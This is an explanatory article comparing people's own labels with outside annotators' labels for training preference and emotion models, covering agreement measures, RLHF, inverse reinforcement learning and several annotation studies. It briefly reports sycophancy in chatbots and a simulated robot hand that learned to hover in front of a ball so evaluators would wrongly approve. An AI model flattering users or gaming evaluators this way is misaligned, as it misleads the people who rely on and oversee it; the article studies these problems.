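# Learning a person's preferences and beliefs: the person's own labels versus outside annotators' labels

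## The two sources of labels and how they are compared

Search engines, chatbots and much other software have to work out what a person wants, feels or believes. Engineers train these systems on labels, which are answers attached to examples, such as "joy" for a post or "better" for one of two replies. The person concerned can supply the label, or an outsider can infer it from what that person wrote or did. The choice of source matters because the two often give different answers.

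Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* that the sentence "I love morning classes" can express either joy or annoyance. Suppose a student posts it after dragging herself to an eight o'clock lecture and labels it "annoyance". A stranger who sees only the four words could read them carefully and still label them "joy". This is intent ambiguity, in which the same words fit several intentions and nothing the stranger can see shows which one the writer meant.

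### Whose state the label describes

The student's "annoyance" is a self-label, meaning a person's own label for their preference, belief, feeling or intention. The stranger's "joy" is an outside label, which another person or a model infers. A language model that reads the post and answers "joy" also produces an outside label, no matter how much text it was trained on.

Both kinds of label describe a private state, which is something a person feels, wants, believes or intends that others cannot observe directly. Language researchers took the term from a 1985 grammar of English. *An Account of Opinion Implicatures* (2014) defines a private state as an attitude that a source holds, optionally toward a target. The source is the only person who can give a self-label for that state.

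An outsider has to infer a person's preference or belief from an observational proxy, which is something visible such as a text, click or choice. In *Authors Should Label Their Own Documents*, Ma, Johnson and colleagues (2025) apply the term to third-party annotation in general and argue that annotators lack "privileged access" to the author's mind. Privileged access is the claim that people know their own private states in a way, or to a degree, that others cannot.

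Knowing your own mind in a way others can't is different from knowing it to a degree others can't. Wright (1998), in *Self-Knowledge*, calls it a truism that for the most part we know ourselves best. He begins with a modest explanation, that each of us is always present when evidence about us turns up and so has seen more of it than anyone else, but argues that this works only for some cases. If the student's advantage is only that she was there for more of her own mornings, a model with her entire message history might match her, but if she knows she is annoyed without consulting evidence, more messages may never be enough. Psychologists also dispute how reliable such access is, and Ma and colleagues claim only that an author's meaning is clearer to the author than to a proxy.

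The evidence that could show a label to be wrong depends on the kind of private state it describes. A preference ranks options, and a person's choices may reveal it. A belief is about how things are and can be sincere but false, and its label records only that the person holds it. Feelings pass, so it matters when the question is asked. An intention is what someone is trying to do or convey, and their next action sometimes reveals it. When a user asked how to make a blanket, Ma and colleagues' chatbot asked why and offered relaxation, a gift, personal use and curiosity as answers, all of which fit the query equally well.

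Some questions call for the outsider's view. Li and colleagues put toxicity and hate speech detection in this class, and Ma and colleagues agree that identifying hate speech requires a third party. A man who posts a slur and labels it "banter" may have reported his intention accurately, but he has no special knowledge of whether the post harms its readers. If anyone has privileged access to that harm, the readers do. A reader who reports "this hurt me" is also giving a self-label, and the post's author is an outsider to that reader's experience.

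### How labels train a model

In ordinary supervised training, a model assigns a probability to each possible label for an example, and is then adjusted to make the recorded label more probable. Over many examples, it learns to predict the labels that whoever labelled the examples would give. If every stranger labels "I love morning classes" as joy, adding another million strangers' labels will only raise the probability the model assigns to joy, even if the writer was being sarcastic.

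Open-ended output, such as a chatbot's reply, has no single correct answer to record. Engineers therefore collect preference data, which are records of which of two or more outputs someone judged better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns those records into a training signal. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the method up to modern neural networks, on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors read a description of one or two sentences for each task, then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. A reward model learned to give every clip a score r that reproduced the contractors' choices under this rule:

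P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. The agent then practised the task using the predicted score as its reward.

Contractors who label a chatbot's answers must guess what an absent user wanted, which they don't have to do when judging a backflip. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3, mostly using prompts that customers had typed. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate and ranked sets of four to nine model outputs. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

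The contractors were told to infer the intent of the user who wrote the prompt, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Each ranking was therefore both a self-label for the contractor's own judgment and an outside label for what the user wanted. Skipping the unclear prompts also removed some of the cases in which the user's own answer would have added most. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor who only reads the prompt may mistake the user's intent, and they describe the resulting model as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

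Professional workforces still generate the preference data for the most popular language models, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Many applications now also collect votes and thumbs-up marks from users, and AI models supply some judgments, in a proportion that outsiders do not know. Whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers is unsettled, according to Lambert, who credits the question to John Schulman, one of Ouyang's co-authors. The concern is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with their stated views at the expense of truth. A user may reward sycophantic answers, while an outsider with no stake in the user's opinion has less reason to.

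### Two measures of agreement

Most comparisons of self-labels with outside labels begin by counting how often they match. Suppose an author marks 30 of her 100 posts as joyful. An annotator also marks 30, including 15 that the author marked.

| | Annotator: joyful | Annotator: not joyful |
|---|---|---|
| Author: joyful | 15 | 15 |
| Author: not joyful | 15 | 55 |

They agree on 15 + 55 = 70 posts, so raw agreement is 70%. That figure overstates how well the annotator recognizes joy, because most posts are not joyful and two people can agree on those without any insight. An annotator who never marked any post as joyful would also score 70%.

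F1 leaves out the posts that neither person marked. *Evaluating human versus machine learning performance in classifying research abstracts* defines it as the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the annotator's "joyful" marks that match the author's, and recall is the share of the author's marks that the annotator also made. Both are 15 of 30 here, so F1 is 0.50. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* gives an equivalent formula in counts, which divides twice the shared marks by twice the shared marks plus all the unshared ones, or 30 / (30 + 15 + 15).

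Cohen's kappa keeps all 100 posts and removes the agreement that chance would produce. If both people marked 30% of posts at random, they would agree on "joyful" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time and on "not joyful" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, 58% in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was available beyond chance, as *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains:

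κ = (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.29

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The Landis and Koch scale classes 0.29 as "fair", though *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, an orthopaedic study that uses the scale, acknowledges that the categories are arbitrary. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), customers' own emotion labels and annotators' labels for the same service messages showed a similar level of agreement, about 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure.

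F1 has no such fixed zero. An annotator who picked 30 of the 100 posts at random would match about nine of the author's picks, for an F1 of 0.30, so the 0.50 in the example is less impressive than it looks. For an emotion that both people mark on only three posts in a hundred, random marking would give an F1 of about 0.03. F1 scores for common and rare emotions are therefore hard to compare directly.

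Neither measure shows whether the author or the annotator is right, because swapping the two in the table leaves both numbers unchanged. High agreement among annotators doesn't show that they are right either, since several strangers can share the same misreading. Ouyang and colleagues' training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often they understood the customer.

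### The criterion problem

Researchers need a standard for calling a label right or wrong. Li and colleagues treat the author's label as the gold standard, so the author scores 100% by construction and an outsider can at best tie. The comparison is useful for measuring how well strangers recover what authors report, but it cannot show that authors report their feelings correctly. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they kept some self-labels that looked spurious because nobody can verify an inner emotion from outside.

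Ouyang and colleagues measured success mainly by outside labelers' preference ratings. To test whether the results generalised, they brought in labelers who had produced none of the training data. A reward model predicted the preferences of labelers outside its training group with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for those inside it. This is good evidence that the model had not merely memorised a few people's tastes. But the new labelers were outsiders too, and the test did not include the customers who wrote the prompts.

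Comparing the accuracy of a person's own labels with that of outside annotators' labels requires a third measure to check both against. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, which tests whether people predict their own behaviour better than their friends and relatives do, Vazire and Mehl (2008) say this measure should be independent of both parties' ratings and represent ordinary life. Self-reports of behaviour are not independent of the person's own ratings, and Vazire and Mehl write that using them "unduly favors self-predictions".

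The earlier research they review shows that which source is more accurate can depend on the criterion. Kolar and colleagues (1996) compared personality ratings with coded behaviour in a laboratory, and acquaintances' ratings correlated with the codings at .44 on average, against .28 for self-ratings. Spain and colleagues (2000) used people's own moment-by-moment reports of emotion as the criterion, and self-ratings did better. Together, the results may suggest that people know their feelings better than their conduct, and W. W. Norton's textbook treatment, *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, cites the Spain study for the claim about feelings. Vazire and Mehl are more cautious because the same people supplied both the self-ratings and the criterion. The Spain result could therefore reflect either real self-knowledge or a habit of describing oneself in the same terms. The textbook may still be correct,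 since *Who Knows What About a Person?* (Vazire, 2010) argues on other grounds that the self should be more accurate about traits that are hard to observe.

In the chatbot study *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), users and third parties both rated how closely a bot's style matched the user's. Users' ratings correlated strongly with how much they liked the conversation, while third parties' ratings correlated only weakly. This favours using users' labels if the aim is to predict liking. But users also supplied the liking scores, and someone who enjoyed a chat may rate everything about it generously.

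The evidence on self-labels and outside labels can be grouped by which of four criteria researchers use. The self-label is the cheapest criterion, but it has the built-in bias just described.

Testing both sources against a later self-label from the same person is somewhat fairer. Ma and colleagues gave a language model five of a user's earlier questions, with answers either from the user or from outsiders, and had it predict the user's answer to a new question. Outside labels can in principle lead to better predictions, if they capture the person better. But the user's own labels still have an advantage, because a habit such as always picking the mildest option carries over from one answer to the next whether or not it reflects a feeling.

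Behaviour, such as a purchase or a choice between two replies, comes closer to independence because nobody has to describe a state in words. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared people's stated priorities for AI responses with the responses they actually preferred. Length was the feature most strongly associated with their choices, but the survey had not covered it, so the stated priorities missed it even though nobody misreported anything. Behaviour is still a proxy, however, and these choices do not show whether longer answers served people better or merely looked more thorough.

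An independent outcome is something that neither labeller supplies, such as a recruit's early discharge from the military or a patient's survival after heart failure. Comparing both labels with such an outcome allows the outsider's label to prove more accurate than the person's own. Vazire and Mehl warn that these events have many causes beyond the person, so even a perfectly accurate label may predict them poorly. Many private states also have no independent outcome. For example, no later event is likely to show how the student felt about her morning class.

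## What an outside observer can recover in principle

Suppose 60% of the people who post "I love morning classes" mean it and 40% are being sarcastic. An outsider who sees only those four words has the same evidence in every case. Her best option is to label every post sincere, which makes her right 60% of the time.

### Why more annotators don't help

Engineers often collect several labels for each example and keep the one that most annotators chose. This works well against independent mistakes. If three annotators each independently misread a clear sentence 10% of the time, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. With "I love morning classes", however, the annotators all lack the same information. If each of them favours the likelier reading, the majority label is "sincere" for every post with this sentence, including the sarcastic ones, and adding more annotators doesn't correct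 the errors.

Voting can still raise poor guessers' accuracy to the 60% limit. Suppose the annotators know that four in ten of these posts are sarcastic, and so label 40% of them sarcastic at random. Each annotator is then right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. In a large crowd, the majority will almost always say "sincere", which is right 60% of the time. But voting discards the fact that 40% of the individual labels were "sarcastic", which is the most useful information in them. A model trained only on the winning labels gets no sarcastic examples of the sentence.

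Authors who mislabel 10% of their own posts, through slips or a misreading of the question, would still be more accurate than the outsider. They lose this advantage only when their error rate reaches 40%.

### What a model gains from other people's self-labels

A model trained on authors' labels is still right only 60% of the time, not 90%, because when someone uses it on a new post from a new person, it has only the text to go on. Its best single answer is still "sincere". The self-labels improved what it learned about the population but added no information about this particular writer.

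The model does learn the right proportions. With 10% noise, 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the self-labels are "sincere" and 42% are "sarcastic", so training pushes the model towards a 58/42 split. The same model trained on majority votes would put almost all its probability on "sincere". Both models give the same top answer, so a test that counts only correct answers would score them equally.

The difference matters if the system can ask a question. Suppose a chatbot can reply at once or first ask whether the user is serious. If it replies at once, it gets the meaning wrong in 40 of every 100 conversations. If it asks first, it gets the meaning wrong in 10, because users' answers are wrong 10% of the time. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the nuisance of one question is less than 30% as bad as a misreading. The chatbot has a reason to ask if its model gives sarcasm a 42% probability, but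 not if that probability is close to zero.

To be right more than 60% of the time without asking, the model needs information about the writer, such as her own earlier labels. Suppose five-eighths of writers are sincere nine times in ten, and the other three-eighths are sincere one time in ten. Overall, 60% of the posts are sincere, but a model that can tell from a writer's past labels which kind she is will be right 90% of the time. Other context can also raise accuracy, such as an earlier post in which she complains about getting three hours' sleep. That context would help a human outsider just as much, so the 60% limit applies to anyone who has only the text.

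### Inferring goals from actions

People's actions are an obvious source of further context. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, tries to infer what someone wants from how they act, much as economists infer preferences from purchases. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes its usual form. An algorithm is given a record of what a person does in each situation and an assumed rule that connects goals to actions. It then looks for a reward function, a score for everything that can happen, that would produce those actions under that rule.

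An observer's conclusions depend heavily on the assumed rule linking preferences to behaviour. Suppose the student sets an alarm for seven every day, turns it off and misses her class. Her behaviour every morning fits two accounts. She may be acting on her real preferences, in which case she prefers sleep to the class, or she may plan sensibly but give in to temptation, in which case she wants to attend and keeps failing.

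Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a very general version of this problem. They divide a person into a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever turns wants into actions, including all biases and mistakes. Even if the observer already knows how the world works and exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. The one-line proof is that a planner can output whatever the person does, regardless of the reward.

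This could be dismissed as a technicality, since scientists reject absurd explanations all the time by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that simplicity does not help here. They measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object, and they construct three absurd accounts that are about as simple as any account can be. Applied to the student, these are:

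- She wants nothing at all, and her planner is a fixed list of what she does.
- She wants, at every moment, to do exactly what she is doing, and she plans perfectly.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and she always picks the worst available action.

In any account that fits, running the planner on the reward function produces her behaviour, so the account cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each absurd account is that description plus a few lines of code, so it is close to the minimum length. A sensible account, in which she wants to pass the course but overrates her willpower, must also specify how strong each weakness is and when it affects her.

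The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, one in which basic operations such as finding a maximum or reversing a sign take little code. Otherwise, someone could design a language that encodes the sensible account as a single zero. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that "reasonable" has no settled definition. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones. Their evidence includes an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a person would have to include such details.

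The problem remains even if the conjecture is false. Reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. The observer therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person who pursues a goal competently from one who pursues the opposite goal and reliably chooses the wrong actions. More observation doesn't help, because this observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

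Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone cannot supply. They point out that humans often agree when they judge one another's motives, so humans must share some of these assumptions. This gives a human annotator an advantage over an algorithm that starts only with the assumption that simpler explanations are more likely, at least when judging people who fit the shared assumptions.

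### What different kinds of data can identify

Working systems avoid the problem by assuming a decision rule. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask how much an observer could learn if that assumption were exactly right. This is a question of identifiability, which is whether the available data could, in unlimited quantity, single out one answer. Their results depend on the kind of data:

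| Data, in unlimited quantity | What it settles | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Actions of someone who always chooses optimally | Which actions are best in the situations observed | How much better they are than the rest |
| Actions of someone who chooses better actions more often, by a known formula | How the actions in each situation compare in value | When the reward arrives, and how it divides among an action's possible outcomes |
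| Error-free comparisons of stretches of behaviour | The ranking of those stretches | At least the scale of the rewards |
| Comparisons with errors that follow a known formula | The reward for everything that can happen | Only the reward for impossible events |

An observer can learn more from a person's comparisons when the person sometimes makes errors. Under the formula that reward models use, someone who picks A over B 73% of the time scores A about one point higher than B. If they pick A every time, the observer learns only that A scores higher, not by how much. Skalse and colleagues warn that estimating the size of the gap this way relies heavily on the exact pattern of errors, and on labellers judging every pair many times.

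If the formula holds, asking people to compare things can reveal more about their preferences than watching them act. Combining two kinds of data also helps when each resolves an ambiguity that the other doesn't. But Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities, and suggest that observing people in several environments would do more to resolve them.

If a system only has to act well in the environment where it learned, several reward functions may lead to the same actions, and it doesn't matter which of them is true. It can matter when the environment changes. Suppose a commuter's bus is empty half the time and packed half the time. Scoring an empty bus 10 and a packed one 0 gives an average of 5 for taking the bus, and so does the reverse scoring, so the commuter's choices can't separate the two. If a new timetable makes nine buses in ten empty, the average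 becomes 9 under the first scoring and 1 under the second, and the observer can't tell whether the commuter will like the bus more or less.

Small errors about the odds can be just as damaging. Scores of 1,000 for an empty bus and −990 for a packed one also average 5 when the odds are even. If the chance of an empty bus is 51%, the average rises to 24.9. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale where 0 means they rank all courses of action identically and 1 is the maximum. They prove that if the observer's assumptions about how the world works differ at all from those the person plans with, the standard methods can't guarantee an error below 0.5. This is a worst case, and the typical error may be much smaller. Some mistakes are also tolerable, such as misjudging how randomly a person chooses, as long as the rest of the formula is right.

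### How a false belief looks like an odd desire

People act on what they believe about the world. *Data for IRL*, a research summary from a Swiss summer programme on existential risk, gives the example of a person who wants to get somewhere quickly but takes the long route because they don't know about a shortcut. An algorithm that assumes they knew may infer that something along the long route attracts them. Asking "Did you know about the shortcut?" would settle this, because the answer is the person's own label for their belief.

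Armstrong and Mindermann describe a harder case, in which a belief and a goal change together. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that Bob probably has a weak hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his manner, that he has a strong one. The call fits both explanations, even though the goals are opposites. Watching her play when she knows Bob's hand would help, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that interpreting even that requires assumptions about how people behave.

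The same confusion affects people who judge an AI system's work. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, human evaluators sometimes approved of a video because they thought the hand had grasped a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. A system that credits the approval to what really happened learns to hold its hand in front of balls. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes crediting the approval to what the evaluator believed had happened. In the paper's model, an evaluator's score adds up the features they believe are present, each weighted by how much they like it. If the system knows that the evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, it can learn that grasping is good.

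An observer who knows the evaluator's beliefs may still be unable to recover their preferences. Suppose an evaluator believes every grasp they see is both firm and gentle, and always gives it 7 points. Firmness might be worth 7 and gentleness 0, or firmness −5 and gentleness 12. If the robot can also produce a grasp that is firm but rough, the observer can't tell from these scores what the evaluator would think of it. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs about what they see cover, in a precise mathematical sense, all the combinations of features that can occur.

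The practical difficulty is finding out what the evaluator believes. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), an earlier paper by Lang and other colleagues, also recovers values from feedback only if the learning system has a correct model of how the human forms beliefs from what they see. Lang and Forré consider an exact model of those beliefs unrealistic. They suggest using large pretrained AI models to build a model that is good enough, but they have not tested this.

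### Labellers' beliefs about the system they are training

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, study labellers' beliefs about how capable the trained system will be, which labelling instructions seldom mention. For example, a labeller might compare two clips of a car, one taking a short road along a cliff edge and the other a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for an excellent driver but much worse for a clumsy one. A labeller who prefers the cliff clip may want a fast journey and trust the car to drive well, but the label records only which clip they chose.

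Dandekar and colleagues model each label as depending on how well the labeller expects the system to behave after training. They then bound the damage from a mistaken expectation. If the labeller's estimate of one action's value is off by δ, the trained system's expected total reward falls short of the best it could have achieved from labelling those clips by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight that the system gives to each future step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 point can cost up to 10. The proof assumes one-step clips, labels without random errors and a system that obeys every label, so it describes a much tidier process than training a chatbot.

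They also ran a simulation in which an agent crossed a seven-by-seven grid with a goal worth 200 points and two cliff squares worth −200 each. The agent acted at random on a set share of steps, and simulated labellers made assumptions about that share. Labellers who assumed the correct share usually produced the best average score, but not always. When the agent never acted at random, labellers who knew this produced an average of 7.92, against 3.47 for those who assumed it acted at random on half the steps. When it did act at random on half the steps, labellers who knew this produced −7.36, against −8.45 for those who assumed it never did. But when it acted at random on one step in ten, labellers who knew this produced 1.47, against 3.11 for those who assumed it never did.

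The human study used videos from a driving simulator. One group of participants first watched a car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks. Dandekar and colleagues analysed 46 people in each group and used only the answers they gave with extreme confidence.

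People who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious clips than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If you drew one person from each group at random, the one who had seen the crash would be 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. The control group did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

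This is reasonable evidence that two sharply opposed videos can make labels differ, but weaker evidence that ordinary labellers' beliefs distort ordinary preference data. The study also can't fully separate the effect of beliefs from that of preferences. Participants who had seen the crash wrote less favourably about the car's abilities, as rated by GPT-4, so their beliefs probably changed. But watching a crash may also make people care more about safety, whatever they think of the car, which would shift their labels in the same direction.

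### Preferences that depend on hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as any information that affects people's judgments but does not reach the model trained on those judgments. This includes a labeller's beliefs, identity, mood and reading of the instructions.

Their main example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on university admissions. Users say whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users come from high-income families and find the information slightly annoying, so leaving it out is worth 1 point to them and including it is worth 0. For the other 20%, including it is worth 10 points and leaving it out is worth 0. On average, including it is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 points and leaving it out is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 points.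 But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so a standard reward model scores leaving it out higher.

The low-income students' answers show which option they prefer, but not how strongly. In the results of Skalse and colleagues, an observer can infer the strength of a person's preference from their errors, because someone who picks an option 80% of the time values it about 1.4 points more than the alternative. In the Pell Grant case, the 80% arises because one group always picks the option and the other never does. The reward model fits the same 1.4-point lead in both cases, and can't distinguish them without data on who gave each answer.

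With more than two options, the model doesn't simply follow the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option wins against the others. To see the effect, return to the people who post "I love morning classes" and suppose a chatbot can congratulate them, ask how the class was or offer sympathy. They rank the replies as follows:

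| | Sincere writers (60%) | Sarcastic writers (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Congratulations | Question |
| Middle | Question | Sympathy |
| Worst | Sympathy | Congratulations |

Congratulations beats each of the other replies 60% of the time, so it averages 0.60. The question beats congratulations 40% of the time and sympathy 100% of the time, so it averages 0.70. Sympathy averages 0.20. The reward model therefore ranks the question first, although a majority prefers congratulations. This may be a sensible compromise when the chatbot can't tell who is sarcastic, but it results from how the training procedure combines people's answers, not from anyone's decision.

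The ranking does match average value in some conditions, for example when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, as it might if labellers are tired or distracted. The two differ when hidden context affects some options much more than others, as income does with the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no fixed method can always recover the average-value ranking from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

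Under the Borda count, people can also gain by lying. If the sincere writers claimed to prefer sympathy to the question, the question's average would fall from 0.70 to 0.40, and congratulations would win with 0.60. Users who expect to use the resulting chatbot have more motive to do this than an outside labeller with no stake in the result. Self-labels can therefore be less trustworthy than outside labels, even when people know their own preferences perfectly.

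As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that give each option a range of scores instead of one. They tested this on data in which some labellers judged which reply was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. In one version of the method, the visible text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the mixed data. The drop is a sign that something unrecorded is affecting the labels, but it doesn't identify the cause, so the designers still have to record the missing context or ask people for it.

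### Self-reports are behaviour too

Answering a question is also behaviour, so an observer has to interpret self-labels too. A student who labels her post "sarcastic" may have meant it sarcastically, or she may have meant it sincerely and felt embarrassed afterwards. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about people's judgments of their own rationality. People's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions, so an observer can't treat their answers as final. Lang and Forré add that people may lack full access to their own values even when they understand a situation perfectly.

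A system that learns from self-labels therefore needs a model of how people report, even if it only assumes that they usually tell the truth. In the original example, 58% of people labelled their posts sincere. If reports are always right, 58% of the posts are sincere, but if 10% of reports are wrong, 60% are, and if 25% are wrong, 66% are. The labels alone don't show which error rate is correct. Asking the same people twice would catch random slips, since two independent answers with a 10% error rate disagree 18% of the time, but someone who is embarrassed both times will give the same wrong answer twice.

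Despite this objection, outside labels are still more uncertain than self-labels because they depend on more assumptions. An observer who infers a goal from actions has to make assumptions about everything that connects wants to behaviour, including what the person believed, how well they plan and which temptations they give in to. Using a self-label requires assuming only that the person understood the question, knew the answer and had no strong reason to misreport it. Those assumptions can fail, but in the sarcasm example they would have to fail 40% of the time before the author's label was no better than a stranger's guess.

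## Studies in which authors and outsiders label the same text

The 60/40 split between sincere and sarcastic writers was an assumption. To find out how often strangers misread real people, researchers need both the writers and the strangers to label the same text. Several groups have done this for emotions, sarcasm and political opinions.

### Emotions in people's own posts

Li and colleagues recruited 123 American social media users, who uploaded screenshots of 729 posts they had written in the past year. For each post, the author ticked every emotion that applied from a list of 27, or "neutral". Six paid annotators then labelled each post from the same list. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed from the author on at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same task.

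The scores below are macro averages, which give a rare emotion such as grief as much weight as a common one such as joy.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched annotators | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Unmatched annotators | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models outperformed matched annotators only in recall. The models tended to tick more emotions than the authors did, while matched annotators tended to tick fewer. Ticking extra emotions at random would have lowered the models' precision, so they did recognise emotions that the annotators missed. But the annotators may have missed some of these because they were rushing, since they spent only a minute or two on each post and had 28 options to consider.

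Cohen's kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45 across the emotions. Anger, love and sadness were among the easiest to recognise, and relief, approval and realization were the hardest.

Outsiders might have picked an emotion close to the author's, such as excitement when the author chose joy. Li and colleagues tested this by merging the emotions into seven broad groups. F1 rose to 0.47 for matched annotators, 0.45 for unmatched ones and 0.54 for the models, partly because broader categories are more common and so easier to match by chance. Even so, the human annotators found only about 40% of the broad emotions that authors had marked.

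These results are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues asked authors which emotions their post expressed, not which ones they felt. One author wrote a post introducing a pet dove called Toki, included a smiley face, and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. The author may have felt all three, but the words don't express optimism, so a reader who leaves it out hasn't clearly misread the post. Other authors chose "neutral" for posts with obviously emotional language. Asking authors what they felt might have made the gap between their labels and readers' labels larger or smaller.

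Language models have improved a great deal since this test, so the 0.40 no longer reflects what they can do. But more recent studies still find gaps between the two kinds of label. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on observers' labels and tested them on speakers' reports of their own emotions. The models' concordance correlation coefficient (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relationship) was about 0.3 for valence, how pleasant a feeling is, and about 0 for activation, how calm or worked up the person is. When speakers talked about something personally significant, the valence score rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. Observers' labels may therefore be a fair substitute when people talk about what matters to them, at least for valence.

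Outsiders' errors also tend to go in particular directions. *CAREBench* (2026) contains 1,000 stories labelled by their writers, who had experienced the events, and five outsiders each labelled 500 of them. The outsiders assigned fewer emotions than the writers did and rated negative feelings as slightly less intense. They also tended to overestimate how urgent the events had been.

### Outsiders who agree with one another

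In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, 179 Dutch speakers each held 12 typed conversations with a customer service bot. The bot was really a student instructed to leave the customer in a positive, neutral or negative mood. The participants then labelled their own messages from the first conversation, and three outsiders labelled one conversation per participant, 838 messages in all.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

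α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Each message could have several labels, so two people could partly agree. If a customer marks annoyance and disappointment and an annotator marks only annoyance, they share one of the two labels, which counts as a disagreement of 0.5. Alpha was 0.61 among the three annotators, which means they disagreed 39% as much as chance would produce. It averaged 0.21 between an annotator and the customer, who therefore disagreed 79% as much as chance would produce.

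Annotators agreed with one another about gratitude, but often not with the customer. Their alpha for it was almost perfect, at 0.96, probably because phrases such as "thank you" are easy to spot. But of the messages that either the customer or an annotator labelled as grateful, only 28% got the label from both, while 56% got it from the annotator alone. A customer who types "thanks" to end a chat may just be polite. For relief, fear and admiration, by contrast, more than 70% of the labels came from the customer alone.

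The annotators' mistakes probably don't explain the whole gap. The customers were acting out written scenarios, such as a problem with a flight, so it isn't clear how much annoyance they felt. They labelled their messages after finishing all 12 conversations, which took about an hour and a half, and they had no training in using the labels. The annotators used "desire" often, and 91% of the desire labels came from them alone. A customer who wants a refund may not think of that as an emotion, in which case both sides understand the message and disagree only about what the label covers.

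### Training on writers' labels and on readers' labels

*Understanding Annotator Perception* (Yeo and Jaidka, 2025) comes closer than a count of matching labels to testing whose labels would make better training data. The study began with 1,400 accounts of expensive purchases. The writers had rated their own emotions, their intentions (such as whether they would recommend the product), and their appraisals, which are judgments about an event, such as how fair it was or who was responsible. Two outsiders then rated each account on the same scales.

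Outsiders' ratings of what the writers intended to do correlated at 0.47 with the writers' own. Their ratings of pleasantness and fairness also matched the writers' reasonably well. Outsiders did worst at judging how far the writers held circumstances responsible for what had happened.

Yeo and Jaidka then trained models to predict whether a writer would recommend the product, with the writer's emotions, appraisals or both as intermediate steps. Accuracy was between 62% and 64% when those steps used outsiders' ratings, compared with 72% to 74% in their earlier work, which used the writers' own ratings. The gap was smaller, at 6 to 7 points, for predicting whether the writer intended to buy again.

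This is direct but limited evidence that a model can learn more from self-labels. The writers themselves reported the intention that the models had to predict, which favours the writers' other ratings. The study is a two-page abstract that gives no margins of error, and its models were small by current standards.

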